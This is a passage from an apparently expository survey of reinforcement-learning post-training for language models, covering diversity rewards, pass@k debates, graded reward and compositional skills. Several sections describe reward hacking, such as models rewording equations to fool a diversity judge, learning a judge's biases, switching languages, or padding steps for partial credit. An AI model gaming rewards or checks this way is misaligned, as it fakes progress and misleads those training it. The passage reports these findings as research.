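In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted final answers instead. They had noticed that GRPO narrows a model's answers even to problems the model has never solved. Since GRPO skips such problems, the narrowing must have spread from solved ones. Chen and colleagues' account of overtraining depends on this kind of spread.

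Their bonus for an answer is

bonus = 1 / √N

where N is the number of times the model has given that final answer to that problem during training. The bonus is 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. Counting is practical because even after many samples, the base models had given fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average.

A mathematics problem usually has one right final answer, so this bonus doesn't distinguish between methods of reaching it. It mostly rewards untried wrong answers, in the hope that the next untried answer will be right. A model could also earn the bonus by attaching a new number to the same reasoning. To prevent this, Song and colleagues updated the model only on the reasoning tokens, not on those of the final answer.

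The bonus helped the models solve more training problems but did not reliably raise their test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that it kept rewarding the models for repeating wrong answers, which teaches them nothing because the same answer always gets the same result when checked. They got better results by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus the first three times it appears and a penalty from the fifth time on. They dropped the bonus for groups in which every answer was right, since it would otherwise have penalized the model for repeating the correct answer.

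They also tried a penalty for repetition within the current group:

penalty = (number of other answers in the group with the same final answer) / (group size)

In the example, each of the seven right answers would get a penalty of 0.75, and the wrong answer would get none. The penalty therefore needs a small weight, or it would cancel the reward for being right.

In groups of eight, the penalty raised the average number of different final answers to unsolved problems from 4.8 to 5.4. For solved problems, the number stayed at 2.3. Both the count with a constant and the penalty beat GRPO at almost every k from 1 to 32, with a Llama model and a Qwen model. Models trained with the count solved more training problems, while those trained with the penalty had more variety at the end.

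A model could exploit either rule. It could avoid the penalty by giving the same set of eight different answers every time, like the pigeons that cycled through a few sequences on easy lag schedules. It could earn the count bonus by filling a group with copies of one rare answer.

### A learned judge of difference

Final answers are no help with a request for a joke or a story. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier on human judgments of whether two responses are equivalent. Their method, DARLING, uses it to calculate

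reward = quality × (share of the other responses that differ from this one)

If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", each of those two differs from two of the other three, so it keeps two-thirds of its quality score. The other two jokes keep their full scores. Because the quality score is multiplied by this fraction, a response can't make up for poor quality by being unusual.

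In the group of eight, a perfect judge would give each A answer 2/7 and B 1. The advantages would be −0.05 for A, +0.66 for B and −0.34 for the wrong answer, close to those from dividing each answer's reward by its number of copies.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 ordinary user prompts and used a separate model to score the quality of the responses. The table shows each model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where another AI model judges the responses, and its number of distinct responses per prompt on a separate test.

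| Training | 8B, win rate | 8B, distinct responses | 70B, win rate | 70B, distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| GRPO with He's reward | 45.6% | 3.53 | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Quality was three to four points lower with He's reward than with GRPO. DARLING caused no such drop, and Li and colleagues think its extra exploration also led the models to better responses. They report gains on competition mathematics too, at both pass@1 and pass@k.

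When asked for one online store that sells leather wallets, the larger Llama model gave Amazon all four times. After DARLING training, its four answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, with different reasons for the two Bellroy answers.

### Remembering earlier correct answers

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, keep a memory of the model's six most recent correct answers to each prompt. They convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A correct answer then gets

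bonus = 1 − (similarity to the most similar answer in the memory or the current group)

new advantage = A + γ × bonus

where A is the usual GRPO advantage and γ sets the weight. Wrong answers get no bonus, however original they are. The memory makes this a kind of lag schedule with partial credit, since an answer earns more the less it resembles recent ones.

ExTra never penalizes a right answer. In the group of eight, GRPO's scaled advantages are +0.38 for right answers and −2.65 for the wrong one. ExTra's bonus would add a little to the +0.38 for each of the six A answers and could add up to 1 for B. The bonus also gives the model something to learn from when all its answers are right, which plain GRPO does not.

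A second part of ExTra handles prompts on which every answer fails. It picks a partial solution that the model wrote with relatively little uncertainty and has the model continue from there. Used alone, this part raised pass@1 slightly but lowered pass@16. The novelty bonus, used alone, raised Qwen3-1.7B's average over six mathematics tests from 47.1% to 51.1% at pass@1 and from 66.4% to 70.6% at pass@16.

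The next table shows how the weight of the bonus affects the complete method.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| ExTra, γ = 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| ExTra, γ = 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| ExTra, γ = 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| ExTra, γ = 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

A moderate bonus improved both pass@1 and pass@16, while a large one made the model worse than GRPO even with 16 attempts. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the gains over GRPO were smaller, at 1.0 point for pass@1 and 2.6 points for pass@16.

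### Different methods or different wording

All of these rewards require a way to tell whether two answers differ. Hou's trainers stopped when they could no longer tell her movements apart, and solutions to a mathematics problem can be just as hard to classify. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classifies two correct solutions as different if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. Seventeen annotators compared 80 pairs of solutions, with two annotators judging each pair, and the two agreed on 80% of the pairs.

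Common automatic measures often disagreed with them. In one case, two solutions that both used the discriminant of a quadratic scored as more different than two that used different methods but similar notation. Correct solutions to the same problem share most of their words whatever the method, and small rewrites, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, can affect the score more than a change of method does.

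This gives a model an easy way to earn the bonus. Suppose the model rewrites the equations in one of the six A answers in the example, and the judge mistakes that answer for a third method. The answer's reward rises from 1/6 to 1, and its advantage becomes +0.63, the same as B's. The advantages of the other five A answers fall to −0.18. Rewording is probably also easier to learn than a new method, because it works on any problem the model can already solve.

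Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a judge to test what training does in practice. It disagreed with the annotators on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B with several diversity rewards and counted the different methods among 16 correct solutions to a problem. One reward was the rule from the worked example, 1 divided by the number of answers that share a method. For that reward, a smaller Qwen model judged the methods during training.

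| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Methods, according to GPT-5.2 | Methods, according to the training judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Bonus for different text | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 | not given |
| Bonus for different equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 | not given |
| Reward divided by answers sharing a method | 29.5% | 66.2% | 1.49 | 1.71 |

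Every kind of training reduced the number of methods. The bonus for different text increased the variety of the text, but about 81% of the increase came from solutions that used the same method. The rule from the example left the model with fewer methods than plain GRPO did by GPT-5.2's count, but almost the same number by the training judge's count. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the training judge's biases. Similarly, one of Manabe's budgerigars satisfied a rule about varied calls by pecking the wall.

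Although the model used fewer methods with this reward, its pass@1 and pass@32 were both higher than with GRPO. So the higher pass@k that He, Song and Hu's teams report doesn't by itself show that their models used more methods. Hu and colleagues also measured variety directly, but the strongest of these measurements uses the same kind of embedding that ExTra rewards. Lee and colleagues tested their judge rewards on only one small model, and a stronger judge might be harder to fool.

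Varied methods are useful if training can produce them. Lee and colleagues also built sets of solutions that had the same size and average quality but differed in how many methods they covered. Sets with more methods gave better results, whether the final answer came from a vote or from picking the best one.

### Agents that take different routes

Difference is easier to define when a model acts in an environment, because a program can record where it goes and what it does. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) let the user choose what should vary, such as the locations an agent visits. Each attempt's advantage rises with its average distance from the other attempts in its group. Failed attempts can receive this credit too.

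They tested the method in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. When the task was to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, an agent trained without the credit took the same route in seven of eight attempts. With the credit, the agent used three different routes and also succeeded every time. Across all tasks, the measured variety of locations rose by about half, while the success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. Rewarding variety in the types of action, rather than in locations, lowered the success rate to 86.8%.

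With a stronger credit, the agent's successful attempts averaged 8.1 steps, compared with 9.2 without the credit, so the agent doesn't seem to have inflated its variety by making pointless detours.

Fu and colleagues then chose tasks with more than one solution and restricted which locations the agents could use. On the unchanged tasks, the varied agent did slightly worse than the other agent (97.5% against 99.2%). It did better when the user had ruled out certain locations (85.4% against 77.1%) and when a location it needed was unavailable (85.4% against 77.9%). These results are stronger evidence of useful variety than a diversity score, because an agent that can solve a task in only one way fails when that way is blocked.

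### Roles as cues

A model that always varies its answers is unhelpful when someone asks for a fact such as Einstein's birthday. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a method that trains a model to vary its answers when the prompt assigns it a role. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a line that assigns it a different numbered role, such as "You are role 3." Each answer earns a reward for quality, plus a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five. The bonus applies only if the answer reaches a quality threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. Without a role, the model is supposed to answer normally.

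Some attempts to earn the bonus were crude. The model could make its answers differ by switching languages, so the reward penalizes answers in the wrong language. It also penalizes long answers.

The trained model gave 40 different shades when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, compared with about 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. When asked six times for a well-received book, the original named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The trained model named a different book in each of its six roles, and four of the titles contained "night".

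MoDA training increased variety beyond what the roles alone produced. Embedding distances between answers were 77% greater after training than when the researchers gave the roles to the untrained model. Training on the diversity bonus without the quality reward produced even more variety, but the model's accuracy collapsed when it used the roles. With the full reward, Qwen3-8B's average score on seven general tests taken without roles rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

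The arrangement looks like Page and Neuringer's experiment, in which the color of the keys signaled whether pigeons had to vary or repeat their sequences. But the pigeons had to vary from their own earlier sequences under a single cue, while an answer in a MoDA role has to differ only from the answers in the other roles. A model that always answered "navy" in role 1, "teal" in role 2 and so on could earn the full bonus without varying its answer to any one cue. A closer animal equivalent would be training pigeons to peck a different fixed sequence for each of six key colors.

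The model did more than that, since six fixed answers can't produce 40 shades. Either its answers varied within a role, or it also responded to role numbers that weren't in its training. To show that it varies on cue, researchers would have to give it the same role many times and compare the variety of its answers with the variety it produces without a role. The main results in *Forty Shades of Blue* measure variety when the model is given roles and general ability when it isn't.

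## Whether graded reward gives a language model behavior it lacked

A reward for difference, like a reward for correctness, can reinforce only answers the model already writes at least occasionally. Animal trainers get around this limit by shaping, and researchers have tried several equivalents on language models. Their results should be sorted by what counts as "new", which can mean a rare response that becomes common, familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, or a form of behavior never seen before.

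### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (April 2025) made the best-known sceptical argument in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models caught up and passed them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

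Yue and colleagues found that a base model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that its trained version could. They also measured perplexity, the average unpredictability of a text's tokens under a model. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions, though this comparison used only two problems and 16 solutions per model. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its results slightly at large k, so lost entropy explained only part of its shortfall there.

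By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that such imitation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, which the reinforcement learning methods of the time could not do.

*OMEGA* (2025) supported the sceptics. After reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed problems that required two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new strategy.

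Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, found the same crossover with a more recent model, Qwen3-14B. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so the fall was a single problem, from 20 solved to 19. A problem that a model solves once in 64 attempts on average will go unsolved in 64 attempts more than a third of the time, so two tests of the same model could easily differ by this much. The more informative result is that the ten problems the base model couldn't solve all stayed unsolved after training.

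Verma also looked for the tokens that training had changed. In 2,048 tokens of mathematical text, the half with the highest entropy accounted for 99.8% of the total change. Training had mostly settled choices that the base model was already unsure about, as the sceptical account predicts. Part of this concentration is unavoidable, because a token with a probability near 100% has little room to become more likely.

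### What a limited number of attempts can show

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. The same model can therefore seem to lack an ability in one test and have it in another. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) likewise point out in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* that K failures in a row don't mean a correct answer has zero probability.

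Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k (the number of attempts per problem), even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution. Lucky guesses can matter at much smaller values of k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would score 23% at k = 256 and 64% at k = 1,024.

To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to AIME problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of six such problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model to four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's success. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test, and there too the base model overtook the trained one when both were given enough attempts.

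Pass@k measures whether a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. It can't establish whether the model has a skill, because that depends on how rare a success can be and still count. A user who asks once will almost never see a solution that the model finds once in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lower pass@k at large k, since training only on wrong answers left pass@256 at or above the base model's level.

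### Partial credit for a movie quote

The experiment closest to shaping comes from Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained models to write one exact line from the film *Forrest Gump*, which compares life to a box of chocolates. The sparse reward was 1 for the line alone, somewhat less if the model added other text, and 0 if the line didn't appear. The graded reward, which they call dense, was

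reward = 1 − D / n

where D is the number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's text into the line, and n is the length of the longer of the two.

The line has 68 characters. If a model stops after "chocolates", it is 36 characters short and earns 32 / 68, or 0.47. If it leaves out only the last word, it earns 0.94. The sparse reward gives 0 in both cases.

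The table shows how often four unmodified models wrote the line before and after training, in tests of 10,000 samples.

| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | above 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With groups of eight, Qwen2-7B would write the line in about one group in four at the start of training, often enough for the sparse reward to work. Qwen3-1.7B would write it in about one group in 26. Clay and colleagues call the sparse-reward run on Qwen3-1.7B a failure and describe its reward curve as flat at zero, which doesn't fit well with the rise from 0.48% to 10.0% in their test. The graded reward still did almost five times better than the sparse one.

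The controls were two altered copies of each model. One copy was first trained on the line, mixed in with other movie quotes. For Qwen3-1.7B, this raised the starting rate to 14.0%, and training with the sparse reward then raised it to 98.7%. The graded reward did less well with this copy, probably because a close approximation earns nearly as much reward as the exact line. The other copy was first trained to avoid the line and never wrote it after training with either reward.

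Clay and colleagues' results suggest that graded reward can make a rare behavior more common. They conclude more broadly that it can teach a model behavior that has almost no probability in the base model. Graded reward worked well from a starting rate of 0.48%, weakly from 0.31%, and not at all for models that hadn't written the quote once in 10,000 samples. Shaping still needs some steps in the right direction to reward, and Qwen3-8B apparently produced none, since its reward stayed flat even with partial credit. A few matching characters can also raise the score without bringing the model closer to the quote.

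Qwen3-1.7B already wrote the line in 0.48% of attempts, which gave it a 71% chance of writing it at least once in 256, so the behavior wasn't new in a strong sense. The quote is famous and was almost certainly in the model's earlier training data. Reward made a rare behavior more frequent, as it did with the rats that learned a hard sequence of lever presses.

### Partial credit for an equation

Clay and colleagues' second task was a problem from AIME 2025, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

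12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, which makes 118. Both counts include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

The sparse reward was 1 for 117 and 0 for anything else. For the graded reward, another language model read each solution and checked for five steps:

| Step | Credit |
|---|---|
| Choosing a workable algebraic approach | 0.05 |
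| Finding the relations between x and y | 0.05 |
| Applying the limits of −100 and 100 | 0.10 |
| Counting the pairs correctly for at least one relation | 0.15 |
| Subtracting the pair counted twice | 0.25 |

A final answer of 117 earned 1 regardless of the steps, and the near miss of 118 earned 0.6. Later steps earned more than earlier ones because a model given equal credit for each might stop after the first three. The researchers also deducted 0.3 for repeating earlier steps without reaching the answer, since a model might otherwise repeat them for more credit.

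Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts before training, 10.2% after training with the sparse reward and 92.2% after training with the graded one. At a 3.9% success rate, the untrained model would need 64 attempts to have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once. So the graded reward again made a rare success common, though the change in reliability was very large.

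The starting rate doesn't fully explain why the sparse reward failed here, because Qwen2-7B began at a similar rate with the movie quote and reached 99.9%. A solution to the equation can take many forms, so one success may do less to make the next one likely.

Clay and colleagues report that the trained model joined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one they had used to prepare a control copy. These solutions would be new as combinations of steps. But they trained and tested the model on the same problem, so the result doesn't show whether it learned to solve other equations of this kind. The researchers also had to know the solution to write the list of steps, just as a trainer has to know what a full circle looks like before rewarding a pigeon's slight turns.

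The copy that had learned to avoid the correct solution never answered 117, but with the graded reward its average score rose to about 0.6, the same score a model would earn by answering 118 every time. The copy may have relearned most of the reasoning and then stopped at 118, since it could only improve by writing 117, which it had learned to avoid.

### Problems in order of difficulty

Another way to shape behavior is to keep the reward at 1 or 0 and arrange the tasks so that the model can succeed at some of them. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in three rounds. In each round, they gave the model up to 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many it needed. They then chose 20 problems, ten that took the model somewhat more than 32 attempts and ten that were just out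 of reach at 256. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to these, and the model in training learned to imitate them. They then trained the model with ordinary GRPO on problems hard enough to be useful but easy enough that some attempts would succeed.

The team tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. On average, its method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. Pass@1 also rose for all five models. The trained models could solve problems that the base models could not solve in the same number of attempts, a change that Yue and colleagues had looked for and not found.

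The worked solutions make it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Each round used only twenty solutions, but Cai and colleagues asked the stronger model to check its work and try several approaches, and the weaker model could apply those habits to any problem. The solutions served the same purpose as the thin wire that guided the box for Epstein's pigeon.

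### Skills in new combinations

Nobody knows everything in an ordinary model's earlier training, so it is hard to tell whether a solution it produces is new. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Such a proof shows that the output is new, but not which part of training supplied the ability. Several teams have therefore built artificial tasks in which they know what the model learned beforehand.

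Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that change a string of letters. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles each letter. Then f turns "cat" into "tac", and g turns that into "ttaacc". The model first learned each function separately through ordinary next-token training, and was then trained with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions, but it couldn't combine them. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model could solve pairs it had never seen, as well as longer chains. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results, so the examples alone can't explain them.

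In a post about the same experiments, Yuan and colleagues also criticize the evidence from pass@k. They argue that the base model catches up with the trained model only on tasks where the base model already does well given many attempts. On such tasks, the trained model has little room to improve at large k.

Other experiments suggest that a model needs to see some examples of combined skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them further. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of problems in a kind of arithmetic with a limited set of numbers, where each result fed into the next problem. If the model had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning on the same chains brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately.

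*Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with Yuan's result. The length of the practice chains may explain the difference, since Yuan's model could practice on pairs, while the model in *Select and Improve* had to start with at least three parts. A model that carries out each step of a chain correctly 40% of the time would complete two steps 16% of the time, so 75% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. It would complete four steps only 2.6% of the time, and 19% of groups would contain a success.

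*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. Its models had to apply four string functions in a row. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. Supervised training on combined functions first raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as many training tokens in total.

The choice of task also matters for models that can already combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems in pairs so that the answer to the first became part of the second. The table shows accuracy on chains of three problems, which neither version was trained on.

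| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These models already solved many of the longer chains after training on single problems, so training on pairs mostly made an existing ability more reliable. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practicing those skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

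Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report the best-documented case in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. They trained a model from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had learned from and could check every step it wrote. They then rewarded only correct final answers. After this training, the model solved new problems that the earlier version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Simply imitating its own correct answers helped only at first.

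Unlike the accounts of Malia and Epstein's pigeon, this experiment includes a record of earlier behavior. The model had learned the basic rules before any reward, so the result supports calling its behavior new in the sense that it put familiar steps in an unfamiliar order. "Rarely solved" could also include a few earlier successes, so the difference between this result and a rare response becoming common is partly one of degree.

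### Agents that recover from mistakes

Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might achieve more if a model could act, see the result and act again. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four kinds of task: writing programs, using software tools, querying databases and crossing a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Most of the training used GRPO with a reward only at the end of each attempt. The trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, unlike the models in Yue's experiments.

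But their individual actions were no better. The researchers put both versions of Qwen3-4B in the same situations and sampled 16 actions from each. They scored moves on the ice grid by their exact value and code by the number of tests it passed. The trained version chose better actions in only 42.8% of situations on the grid and 46.8% in programming.

The result changed when the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the agent's turn. The trained version then did better in 65.7% of situations on the grid and 67.3% in programming. It also completed the task more often (51.3% vs. 38.6% on the grid and 38.5% vs. 22.9% in programming).

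An agent needs spare turns to benefit from being better at recovering from mistakes. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues allowed only a few, the trained agents' lead shrank or disappeared. To see how this can happen, suppose that a task has ten steps and that every mistake ends the attempt unless the agent corrects it.

| Imaginary agent | Each step right | Mistakes corrected | Success with spare turns | Success without spare turns |
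|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90% | 20% | 43% | 35% |
| Trained | 89% | 60% | 64% | 31% |

The trained agent is slightly worse at each step but much better overall, as long as it has time to correct its mistakes.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues checked whether the trained agents did anything unfamiliar by calculating how probable their actions were under the base model. The base model assigned the agents' single actions only slightly lower probability than its own. It assigned their complete successful attempts far lower probability than the trained model did, and the gap grew with each turn. The researchers suggest that training taught the agents to join ordinary actions into long sequences that the base model would seldom complete.

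That gap can be large even if the models differ only slightly at each step, because a model normally gives its own text a higher probability than another model does, and small differences add up over a long attempt. The base model might also succeed by a different route, so a low probability for one sequence doesn't mean that it would fail the task. The trained agents kept their lead as the number of attempts grew, which is stronger evidence that they gained something from training. Like the composition experiments, this result supports the view that training can produce new arrangements of familiar actions. The likelihoods provide no evidence of a new kind of action.

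On the ice grid, graded reward that scored each move by its exact value made the agents much less dependent on spare turns. Exact scores seldom exist for practical work. The researchers had none in the tests with software tools, where two methods that estimate credit for individual steps did about as well as plain GRPO when turns were scarce.
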